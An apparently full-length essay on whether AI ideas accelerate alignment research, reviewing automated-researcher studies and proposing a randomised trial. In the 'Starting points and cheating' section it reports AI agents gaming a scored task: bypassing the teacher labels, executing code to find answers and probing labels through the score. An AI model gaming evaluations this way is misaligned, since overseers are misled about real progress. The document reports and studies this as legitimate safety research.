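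Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has also credited AI with some of the laboratory's recent progress. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he did not claim the process runs without people.

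Kavukcuoglu also linked self-improvement to a faster release schedule, and the laboratory released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But a laboratory can release models more often without improving them any faster, and a count of releases can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of more staff or computing power.

None of these accounts separates brainstorming from other uses of AI. Faisal says AI now helps with designing model architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging at Google DeepMind. Only the first clearly involves new research ideas. METR's assessment of Anthropic measured progress on well-specified tasks, so it can't show whether the company's researchers are choosing better projects.

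Laboratories could collect more relevant records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that they track how researchers divide their time. If a laboratory recorded the hours spent choosing ideas separately from the hours spent coding, it could see whether AI was reducing the time spent choosing. To find out whether researchers were choosing better ideas, it would also need to record which ideas they dropped and after how many hours.

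## What is known about AI ideas in alignment research

Some alignment researchers run experiments in which they train and test existing models, while others do conceptual work on what could go wrong with far more capable models and how to prevent it.

The results of experimental work can often be scored. Suppose a chatbot suggests a new way to train a model to stick to a correct answer when a user disputes it. The idea succeeds if the model does this more often on questions it wasn't trained on and gets no worse at anything else. A researcher could test this on a small model in about a day, though testing it on a large one might take weeks.

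Conceptual research often has no score to show whether an idea is good. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide questions she couldn't settle alone. The idea succeeds if honest arguments reliably win, even when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) gives debate as an example of conceptual research, some of which became testable only as models improved. Eight years after debate was proposed, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote, warns that it may not be enough to supervise AI systems doing alignment research, but leaves the question open.

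### Nine agents and a scored problem

The fullest test of AI ideas in alignment comes from experimental research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model to outperform the weaker model that teaches it. The weak model teaches by labelling training examples, for instance by marking which of two chatbot answers is better. Some labels are wrong, and a strong model that simply copied them would repeat the weak model's mistakes. The setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, which they may one day have to do.

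The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 65% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

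Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents worked in parallel, sharing their findings and code, and reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. In the example above, the student's accuracy would be 64.6% with the best human-tuned method and 79.4% with the agents' method.

The comparison was uneven. The two people would have put in 112 hours if they worked eight hours a day for seven days, and they tuned known methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring without limit, so they may have partly fitted their methods to the test.

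*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR on new data of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding.

In a test closer to real use, Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives its PGR as 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied it badly, because they tried only one simple way of extracting the model's preferences.

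### Starting points and cheating

Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from, such as using tools for examining a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. Agents without these directions soon settled on a few similar ideas and reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline, well short of 0.97.

In earlier development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to start from. These agents made much less progress than agents given only a vague direction. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and the agents kept pursuing them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have changed direction. Agents with only a vague direction tended to run a small test of an assumption before committing to it. Wen and colleagues did not repeat this comparison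 at full scale.

Some of the agents' ideas were ways to cheat. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. Nobody on the team had predicted any of these tricks, and a researcher who looked only at the scores would have mistaken them for good ideas.

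### Human ideas against the agents' ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with experienced safety researchers. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Testing a method took about half an hour of training on one chip. For seven of the faults, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas in total.

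The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how well the ideas performed. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The size of AI's lead over humans also depends on which human ideas are counted. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on deception, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

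The best human and AI ideas on deception were also very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement planted in the prompt was true. A person had found the central idea within a working day, so the agents' advantage probably came from refining and testing it many times.

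Human ideas did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents had read the same survey of earlier research, which may already have covered much of what the human ideas offered. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving each of five agents a different human idea made their methods more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. It isn't clear why different starting points helped so much in the first study and not in this one.

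Chen and colleagues also pushed the agents to be original by having an AI judge reject unsurprising proposals. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. They then used Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to bring out bad behaviour, to compare the more novel method with the usual one. The more novel method was much safer for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy.

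Even in experimental work, a method can score better on a test without being much of an improvement. When agents tried to improve a single test of resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2.0% on one related test and made the model worse on another (−11.9%). On deception, a method from the middle of the agents' rankings did about as well in the Petri audit as the top-ranked method. Chen and colleagues audited only a few methods, so it is unclear whether the later improvements were worth anything.

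The second study had more success with a large model. In about 60 hours, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65% of the gap for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. However, the comparison used the Petri audit, which the agent had been optimising its results on.

### Lessons for a person with a chatbot

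Neither study measured uplift, because neither compared researchers who had AI help with researchers who didn't. But they suggest that an AI model's ideas are much better when it can test them. A researcher who asks a chatbot for twelve project ideas gets something like the pool of ideas that Claude wrote in advance, which worked badly for the agents. She might do better to ask for a few broad directions and the smallest experiment that would rule each one out.

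Wen and colleagues report spending "far less time" understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. Nobody timed this, and they could use a score to identify which solutions were worth reading. Without a score, they would have had to study the failures as well.

When a problem has a trustworthy score, brainstorming may not be the best use of AI. A researcher could instead have agents both propose and test ideas, while she chooses what to measure and looks for cheating. In the second study, agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, whereas the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Anthropic suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them. Researchers can't divide the work this way when a problem has no score.

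### Testimony from conceptual researchers

How much AI brainstorming could speed up alignment researchers depends on how much of their time they spend brainstorming, which varies widely. In a 2022 survey of 22 people, one respondent who ran experiments spent 15% of the time developing and writing down ideas and 50% programming. Another spent 60% of the time thinking alone. If AI halved the time the first spent on ideas and the second spent thinking alone, and changed nothing else, the first would work about 8% faster and the second about 43% faster. The second figure is probably too high, since not all thinking is a search for new ideas.

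Not all respondents wanted more ideas. One had already produced too many to organise, and another said the biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was good. Several placed a high value on conversations with colleagues, even though they spent little time on them. A model that gives useful criticism might therefore help more than one that lists projects.

In 2024 Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, wrote that models were useful for programming but not for alignment theory. Faulty code could still save time, because Demski could keep pointing out errors until it worked. On theory, the models tended to agree enthusiastically and repeat Demski's own points, and their structured arguments were usually wrong. Demski did not test this systematically, and the impressions mostly concerned models older than Claude 3, so they are weak evidence about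 current models.

A similar account appears in a March 2026 discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. Agent foundations is the attempt to define ideas such as goals and agency precisely enough to reason about the safety of very capable AI. One researcher in the field wrote that a colleague, David Lorell, tried to hand a task to a model at least once a day. The researcher said the models were "almost always useless" for anything new, though they were good at finding known facts and could occasionally complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple.

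In a later version of the discussion, a participant asked whether newer models, including Claude Fable, were any different. One reply was that AI was still mostly a better search engine, except in programming, which Claude Code had sped up dramatically even before Fable. Another was that the "jury's still out", though the newer models were clearly better at what earlier ones already did fairly well. The participant who asked had noticed no significant difference but admitted to getting lazy about testing. Negative opinions can go out of date because someone who has found models useless for theory has little reason to keep trying them.

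Other researchers report that AI has helped them with conceptual work. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that he found models helpful partners for thinking through conceptual questions, and judged them better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, an October 2026 post in LessWrong.ru's feed of LessWrong posts, *Сборщик RSS-лент*, describes a mathematical theory of how people can fail to coordinate with their future selves. It credits AI with substantial help in developing the mathematics. The work was part of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

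These positive accounts deserve as much weight as the negative ones, and the two sets don't necessarily conflict. Discussing a philosophical question or working out a theory's mathematics is different from finding the central concept of a new theory. The accounts also come from different years and involve different models. All are self-reports, and none includes an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. Together they make it plausible that AI now speeds up parts of conceptual research, but they can't establish by how much, or whether the ideas are better.

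### Few experts and slow feedback

Few people can judge conceptual alignment work, and judging it takes them a long time. Redwood Research built a dataset called LMCA to test how well models evaluate arguments about AI safety, philosophy and decision theory. Epoch AI reports that it contains 1,461 arguments against 560 texts that each defend a position. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments. To check the ratings, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments and then discussed them for seven or eight hours in total. If everyone attended throughout, the discussion alone took half an hour to an hour of expert time per argument.

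That effort produced fairly consistent ratings. Redwood's researchers estimate that a perfect judge's scores would correlate with theirs at about 0.85. But the experts were rating single arguments with a detailed rubric, and had discussed and revised their largest disagreements. Choosing between whole research proposals is harder, as the near-chance agreement in *TASTE* showed. An expert could also correctly call an objection strong without knowing whether the position it attacks is false.

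Alignment researchers get slow real-world feedback on their ideas, or none. A team working on AI capabilities can train a model, measure its performance and try again. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead use substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply for the powerful system, since an idea that does well on every substitute may still fail there.

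Several substitutes can also be wrong for the same reason. Three experiments that each had a 10% chance of being misleading would all mislead only once in a thousand cases if their errors were independent, but could all mislead 10% of the time if they depended on the same doubtful assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors to be more common in research done by AI, because copies of a model have the same training. A researcher who asks a second copy of a chatbot to check the first one's idea therefore learns less than she would from an independent reviewer.

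### Disagreement and persuasive errors

Alignment researchers also disagree about what counts as progress. Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual work is almost the only kind that matters, and others who think it is almost irrelevant. Averaging their ratings can hide this disagreement. If five experts give a theoretical proposal 9 out of 10 and five give it 2, it averages 5.5, the same as a proposal that all ten find mediocre. Whether an AI model appears to help with conceptual research may depend largely on which experts rate its ideas.

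Carrying out an experimental idea can expose its weaknesses, as in Si's trial, where scores fell after execution. A conceptual idea may never be tested this way, so a persuasive mistake can survive for years. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warns that a growing number of people believe they have made an important discovery with a language model when they haven't. It covers science in general, where an experiment or a known result can often settle the matter. With a new theory of what makes an AI system's goals safe, the argument may be the only thing researchers can check.

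Training can make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train models to win human approval, the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model produces 100 ideas, 10 of them sound, and a researcher keeps all the sound ones and rejects 90% of the bad ones. She keeps 9 bad ideas along with the 10 sound ones. If a later model's bad ideas are more convincing and she rejects only 60% of them, she keeps 36, and nearly four in five ideas on her list are bad.

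AI judges may help with the easier cases. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training a model on expert ratings brought its judgments of critiques closer to the experts'. Most of the improvement came from recognising low-quality critiques, many of them written by AI models. A judge like this could filter out a chatbot's worst objections to a researcher's theory, but she would still have to decide whether the most convincing ones were right.

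## How to design a trial that separates acceleration from inspiration

Even though feedback is slow and experts disagree, a trial could measure whether AI ideas speed up alignment research. It would have to fix the research questions in advance, randomly choose which ones get AI ideas, and wait long enough to see the results. The design proposed below combines methods from published studies, but nobody has run it, and its figures are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

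### Questions listed in advance

The organisers recruit 100 alignment researchers and ask each to list eight open questions she plans to start on in the next six months. Each question should take about 40 hours of work. It could be experimental, such as whether a method for detecting lies in short answers also works on long ones, or conceptual, such as whether honest debaters still win when the judge can't read the whole argument.

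As in METR's first trial with developers, the researcher commits herself before she knows which questions will get AI help. For each question, she writes down how many hours she expects to need without AI ideas, how important the answer is, and what result would make her drop an idea or count it as confirmed. If she set the standard for confirmation later, she might lower it out of excitement after an AI session, and AI would appear to have made her faster. For a conceptual question, the test might be whether two named colleagues can find a fatal flaw in her written argument within an hour. A persuasive but mistaken argument could pass that test, so judges also look at the results months later.

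The trial then randomly assigns two of her eight questions to each of four conditions, randomizing experimental and conceptual questions separately as far as the numbers allow. Becker and colleagues tried a similar balancing scheme but abandoned it after 25 tasks because the developers' lists were too short. Requiring eight questions avoids that problem but excludes theorists who spend years on a single question.

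### Four conditions

In every condition the researcher can use AI to write code and search the literature. Only the help with ideas differs:

- Working alone, she starts on the question as she normally would, with no special session.
- With AI ideas, she spends an hour with a model, starting from twelve ideas it has written for her question.
- With a human colleague, she spends an hour discussing the question with another researcher in the field.
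- With placebo prompts, she spends an hour with material that isn't specific to her question.

The hour counts towards the time she spends on the question. The organisers also record the colleague's hour, since a laboratory would have to pay for both people.

Half of the placebo sessions use generic prompts. To imitate a conversation, a chat program asks a fixed series of questions, such as "What have you assumed without testing it?", whatever the participant answers. The other half use twelve ideas that the model wrote for another participant's question. These match real AI suggestions in length, fluency and confidence. Participants will usually notice that the ideas don't fit their own question, so the consent form has to warn everyone that some ideas may come from another problem and need adapting.

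| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| AI ideas and working alone | The whole effect of an AI session, including the pause to think and the expectation of help |
| Placebo prompts and working alone | The effect of pausing to think and expecting help |
| AI ideas and placebo prompts | The effect of ideas written for this question |
| AI ideas and a human colleague | How well a model can replace a colleague |

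Suppose a question takes researchers 100 hours alone, 90 with placebo prompts and 80 with AI ideas. The AI session cuts the time by 20%, but half of that saving comes from pausing to think or expecting help, since placebo prompts produce it too. The ideas themselves cut the time by only 11%, from 90 hours to 80. If placebo prompts did as well as AI ideas and both beat working alone, the whole saving would come from pausing or expecting help, and researchers could get it from a list of good questions instead.

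The model writes twelve ideas for each of the 800 questions before any question is assigned to a condition, but researchers see the ideas only for questions in the AI condition. Judges later check how often the idea a researcher pursued resembles one on the list for that question. If that happens for 50% of questions with AI ideas and 30% of questions worked on alone, researchers would have thought of many of the model's ideas anyway, and the list changed what they pursued on only about one question in five.

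### The case for a placebo

People can perform differently because they believe that AI is helping them. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an adaptive AI was supporting them. In experiments with 369 and 100 participants, this belief raised people's expectations of their own performance, which stayed higher after they had finished. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, though good puzzlers may have expected to do well.

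Warning researchers not to expect much from AI may not remove the effect. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI system even when led to expect poor performance from it. Both studies used short tasks, so nobody knows whether such an effect would last through 40 hours of research.

Trials of treatments delivered by software measure larger effects when their control conditions are less stringent, according to the review *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*. A waiting list, for example, doesn't control for patients' expectation of benefit. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* reviewed 19 studies of brain training in healthy older adults. Ten had no active control, meaning a comparison activity similar in form to the training, and nine of those ten reported a positive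 result. Some of the training may have worked, but those studies can't separate its effect from the effect of expecting to improve.

A placebo can also have effects of its own. *TIDieR-Placebo* (Howick, Webster and colleagues, 2020), a guide to describing placebos in trials, gives the example of the flu drug oseltamivir. In some trials, the placebo contained a substance probably added to imitate the drug's bitter taste. That substance can upset the stomach, so the trials may have underestimated the drug's stomach side effects.

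Placebo prompts could hide a benefit of AI in the same way. "What is the cheapest experiment that could prove you wrong?" is a useful question for almost any project, and an idea written for someone else's problem can work as a distant analogy. The trial therefore needs the condition in which researchers work alone, to show how much the placebo helps by itself. Howick and colleagues also recommend describing the placebo and the real treatment side by side in a table, so readers can see what differs.

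Psychotherapy trials have the closest version of this problem. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* explains that talking therapies share common factors, including an empathetic practitioner and expressions of hope. A good placebo has to reproduce these without using the technique under test. Chatbots often praise the user's thinking, so the scripted program should offer praise about as often as the model does.

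Wang and colleagues decided against a placebo email because of the risk of spam. That risk is smaller here because researchers have agreed to take part and the organisers pay them for the hour.

### Four outcomes

To measure felt inspiration, the organisers ask the researcher to rate the session from 1 to 10 as soon as it ends and to estimate how many hours it will save her. When she works alone, they ask her after her first hour on the research question. Because her estimate is in hours, they can compare it with the measured difference between conditions. If researchers think AI sessions save 15 hours on average and the real saving is 3, they have overestimated the benefit fivefold.

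She then writes a one-page plan, which a language model rewrites in a uniform style. Several experts rate each plan without knowing the condition, because individual ratings are noisy. Traces of AI help may remain after the rewriting. Chen and colleagues tested whether models could tell which of their 70 student proposals came from teams with an AI partner. GPT-4.1 was right 67% of the time on the original text and 60% on the standardised text, where guessing would give 50%. A smaller model trained for the task was right 66% of the time on the standardised text. The trial's raters should therefore also guess the condition of each plan, so that the organisers can check whether they favoured plans they believed were written with AI help.

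The main measure of speed is how many working hours the researcher takes to confirm or drop the idea she chose. She also records calendar days, since an AI agent may run experiments while she does something else. If a session leads her to replace the question with a better one, the new question stays in the same condition, and the hours already spent count toward its total.

Some questions will still be open when the trial ends. Excluding them would favour whichever condition had the most unfinished projects, so the analysis treats each one as having taken at least the hours spent on it so far. Statisticians call this survival analysis, because medical researchers use it for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

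Measuring only the time to reach a verdict can mislead, because researchers would finish fastest by rejecting every idea. Suppose each condition has 200 questions. Without AI, researchers spend 40 hours per question and confirm 60 ideas, or about 133 hours per confirmed idea. With AI, they spend 32 hours per question but confirm only 40 ideas, or 160 hours per confirmed idea. Researchers using AI therefore spend 20% less time on each verdict but 20% more on each confirmed idea.

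Three experts judge what came of each question at six months and again at twelve, by which time other people may have built on the result or found a mistake in it. Researchers write a two-page report on each question, even if they dropped the idea, and leave out the condition. The judges read the report and score how much the result matters and how much they trust it. At half an hour per report, the two rounds would take 2,400 hours of expert time, which is a lot for a small field. The judges should include people who disagree about the value of conceptual work, and the organisers should publish each judge's scores as well as the averages.

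### Patterns to look for

| Outcome | Real acceleration | Benefit of pausing | Mere inspiration | Harm through fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt inspiration | High with AI | High with AI and placebo | High with AI | High with AI |
| Blind ratings of plans | Same or higher with AI | Same or higher with AI and placebo | Same or higher with AI | Same or higher with AI |
| Hours until a verdict | Fewer with AI than with placebo or alone | Fewer with AI and placebo than alone | Same in all three | More with AI, because failing ideas last longer |
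| Share of ideas confirmed | Same or higher with AI | Same or higher with AI and placebo | Same in all three | Lower with AI |
| Results at 12 months | As good or better with AI | As good or better with AI and placebo | Same in all three | Worse with AI, with ideas closer to the model's list |

The outcomes in the top two rows look much the same whether AI speeds up research, does nothing or causes harm. Most studies stop there because researchers can measure those outcomes within a week. Only the lower three rows can show whether the AI session helped, and they take months to fill in.

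Real data might not match any one column. AI might shorten the time to a verdict but also lower the value of the results, for instance by steering researchers towards safe, easy ideas. The hours per confirmed idea would not reveal that loss of value, but the judges' scores might. Early verdicts are also ambiguous, since a researcher who drops an idea after five hours may have spotted a flaw quickly or given up too soon. To help tell which, the organisers could pay other researchers to continue work on a random sample of the dropped ideas for about 40 hours each.

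The organisers should write down these patterns before they see any data. Otherwise they could present almost any result as a success for AI, because at least one of the five outcomes is likely to favour it.

### How many questions

Research times are very uneven, because a few questions take many times longer than the rest. Analysts therefore compare the logarithms of the times, which turns a percentage change into a fixed difference. The number of questions each condition needs is

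*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log times, and δ is the size of the effect on the log scale. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the trial would detect a real effect of size δ four times in five.

For a 20% cut in time, δ is the natural logarithm of 1/0.8, or 0.223. If σ is 0.8,

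*n* = 2 × 7.85 × 0.64 / 0.0498 ≈ 202

The trial therefore needs about 200 questions per condition, or 800 in total. At 40 hours per question, that is 32,000 hours of research, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Paying participants $150 an hour, as METR paid the developers in its study, would cost $4.8 million, though most of them would have done similar work anyway.

A standard deviation of 0.8 means that about two-thirds of questions take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one. If a typical question takes 40 hours, that range is 18 to 89 hours. This is roughly in line with the trial by Becker and colleagues, whose confidence interval and number of tasks imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.77, or about 0.62 after allowing for the developers' forecasts. But those were coding tasks of about two hours. Research questions may vary more, and with a standard deviation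 of 1.2 each condition would need about 450 questions.

Two features of the design reduce the number. Each researcher works in all four conditions, so the analysis can compare her with herself and ignore the fact that some people are always slower. Her forecasts also explain part of the variation between her questions. If ρ is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between researchers, and *r* is the correlation between forecast and actual log times for the same researcher's questions, then

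reduced *n* = *n* × (1 − ρ) × (1 − *r*²)

| Analysis | Assumptions | Questions per condition |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | | 202 |
| Researchers compared with themselves | ρ = 0.2 | 161 |
| Forecasts taken into account | *r* = 0.6 | 129 |
| Both | ρ = 0.2, *r* = 0.6 | 103 |
| Both, with poor forecasts | ρ = 0.2, *r* = 0.3 | 147 |

An *r* of 0.6 matches the developers' forecasts in METR's first trial. After Becker and colleagues adjusted for those forecasts, differences between developers explained very little of the remaining variation, so the two savings may overlap in practice. Researchers are also probably worse at forecasting a 40-hour question than developers are at forecasting a two-hour task.

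*LitPivot* (2026) is a small precedent for comparing researchers with themselves. In that study, 17 computer and information scientists each developed one research idea with a new AI literature tool and another with a text editor and a simpler AI assistant. Most were doctoral students, and the study had no condition in which they worked without AI.

The trial should favor more researchers over more questions per researcher. AI may help some people and hinder others, and only adding people averages out that variation. To detect a 20% cut in time, the standard error of the measured effect can be at most about 0.08 on the log scale. If the true effect varies between researchers with a standard deviation of 0.3, a trial with 16 people has a standard error of at least 0.3 / √16, or 0.075, however many questions each person answers. With 100 people, that minimum falls to 0.03.

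Testing AI ideas against placebo prompts is harder than testing them against working alone, because the difference is probably smaller. In the example where pausing accounts for half of the hours saved, AI ideas cut the time by 11% compared with the placebo. Detecting that difference takes about 720 questions per condition, or 460 with good forecasts. With 200 questions and good forecasts, the trial would miss it more than half the time.

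If the trial found no difference at all between AI ideas and placebo prompts, its interval would still run from a 12% cut in time to a 13% increase, which would rule out a large benefit from the ideas but not a modest one. The organisers could narrow the interval slightly by dropping the colleague condition and dividing its 200 questions among the other three. They should also name one main comparison in advance. If they gave three comparisons equal weight and used a Bonferroni correction, each condition would need about 270 questions instead of 202.

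### Known problems and their remedies

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had worked on 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. Many of the problems the experts described would affect this trial, and Paskov and colleagues warn that every solution has drawbacks.

Reporting standards from medicine help here because they require researchers to disclose such problems. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should include. A team that drafts its answers before the trial has to decide whom it will analyse and how it will handle missing data, even though the list doesn't prescribe how to run a trial.

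AI models may change during the study. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that "the same exact model" had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. To prevent this, the organisers can arrange for the developer to keep one version available until the last session. The model writes all the lists of ideas at the start, so an update could affect only the conversations. But with sessions spread over six months and judgements a year later, the results would describe a model at least 18 months old. If the organisers instead let everyone move to a new version on the same day, the comparison stays fair but measures the effect of a changing product. Either way, CONSORT requires them to report what participants actually received.

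Researchers may use AI for ideas when they aren't supposed to. Some of Paskov's experts suggested restricted laptops or blocked websites, but these won't work here because everyone needs AI for code. The organisers can instead check AI transcripts for discussions of ideas, though this reduces privacy because the transcripts contain unpublished research. They can also let people admit at the end to breaking the rules, without penalty. Payment should depend on hours worked, because rewards for good results would tempt people to cheat.

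If researchers cheat by getting AI ideas for 20% of the questions they are meant to tackle alone, a true 20% cut in time will look like 16%, and each condition will need about 315 questions to detect it. Removing those questions would make things worse if people cheat mainly when they are stuck, because the easy questions would be left in that condition. The main analysis should therefore keep every question in the condition it was randomly assigned to. The same rule applies when researchers ignore the AI's ideas. In the labelled recordings of Becker and colleagues, developers didn't use AI on 16% of the tasks where they could have.

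Some researchers will refuse to take part, as METR found when developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants in this trial keep AI for everything except ideas, which should make them more willing to join. The organisers can also promise to give each researcher the unseen lists for all her questions once the trial ends. They shouldn't release a list as soon as she reaches a verdict, because she could drop a question early to get it. Higher pay would attract more people but cost more. The organisers should ask anyone who declines to fill in a short questionnaire about how much she uses AI, so that readers can see what kinds of researchers are missing. The results would still apply only to people willing to give up AI ideas for a while.

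Researchers who join the trial may withhold the questions they most want AI help with. To prevent this, the organisers could take the questions from an existing document, such as a grant proposal or a team's project plan, and ask researchers to give a reason and a time forecast for each question they leave out. This takes more work, and some alignment researchers can't share their plans because of confidentiality or security. A researcher may also abandon a question after learning which condition it was assigned to. In Becker's trial, developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they were too hard. In a research trial, abandoning a question is a result, so abandoned questions stay in the analysis, along with the hours spent on them.

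Blinding is the problem with the weakest remedy. The researcher knows whether she talked to a colleague, and she will often recognise borrowed ideas. The organisers can ask her before each session how much she expects it to help, and afterwards whether she thinks the ideas were meant for her question. For placebo sessions, a simple blinding index based on a method that Howick and colleagues mention is

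blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all sessions

Guessing would give an index of 0, and an index of 1 means that everyone recognised the placebo. If 70 of 100 researchers recognise the borrowed ideas, 20 believe the ideas were for their question and 10 are unsure, the index is 0.5. However, asking researchers about this can make them suspicious in later sessions. Paskov and colleagues also point out that expectations are part of how people use AI in practice. A laboratory deciding whether to buy AI tools may want to include the effect of expectations, while someone studying the quality of AI ideas would want to remove it.

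If the same researchers work in all four conditions, an idea from an AI session on one question may help them with another. Choosing eight unrelated questions would reduce this problem, but most researchers work on related ones. Participants at the same laboratory may also share ideas. Recruiting only one or two people from each laboratory would limit the sharing, though a small field may not have enough laboratories.

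Hopewell and colleagues also ask for the trial's registration, its analysis plan and details of how others can get the data. Readers have good reason to want all three after the materials study that MIT disowned. Alignment researchers might object to publishing descriptions of unfinished ideas, but the organisers could still release the times and scores.

### A version for one research group

A single group could run a smaller trial within three months. Eight researchers each list six questions that should take a day or two to answer, such as whether a pilot experiment is worth extending. Someone outside the group randomly assigns three of each person's questions to AI ideas and three to placebo prompts. For each question, the researchers forecast how many hours it will take, rate the brainstorming session, estimate how much time the session will save, and log the hours until they reach an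 answer. Members of another group judge the results blind. At about 10 hours per question, the 48 questions take 480 hours, most of which the group would have spent on research anyway.

The group should try out the prompts first, because a placebo that irritates people would make AI look better than it is. Participants in the Microsoft research sprint run by Sankaran and Banerjee called adversarial prompts "too aggressive" and role-play "surface level".

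This version could test whether felt inspiration depends on the content of the ideas. If ratings on the 10-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, 24 sessions of each kind are enough to detect a difference of about 1.6 points. If sessions with someone else's ideas felt almost as useful as sessions with relevant ones, the group would have a good reason to stop judging AI tools by how inspired people feel. The trial would also show how often people break the rules or abandon questions, and estimate the spread of log times to within about 10%. A team planning the full trial needs these figures. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) provides a reporting checklist for pilot trials of this kind.

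This trial could not settle whether AI ideas speed up the group's research. Even with good forecasts, 24 questions per condition can reliably detect only cuts in time of about 40% or more. If the two conditions came out equal, the interval for the effect would run from a 30% cut to a 44% increase. The trial also has no condition in which researchers work alone, so the group couldn't tell whether either kind of session was better than getting on with the work.

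Members of one group talk to each other, and judges from a neighbouring group may recognise whose project they are reading. Eight volunteers from one group can't represent alignment researchers in general. Three months is too short to see whether a confirmed idea mattered. Brainstorming is most likely to help researchers make a better choice of what to work on for the next year, and a trial that uses two-day questions would mostly miss that benefit.
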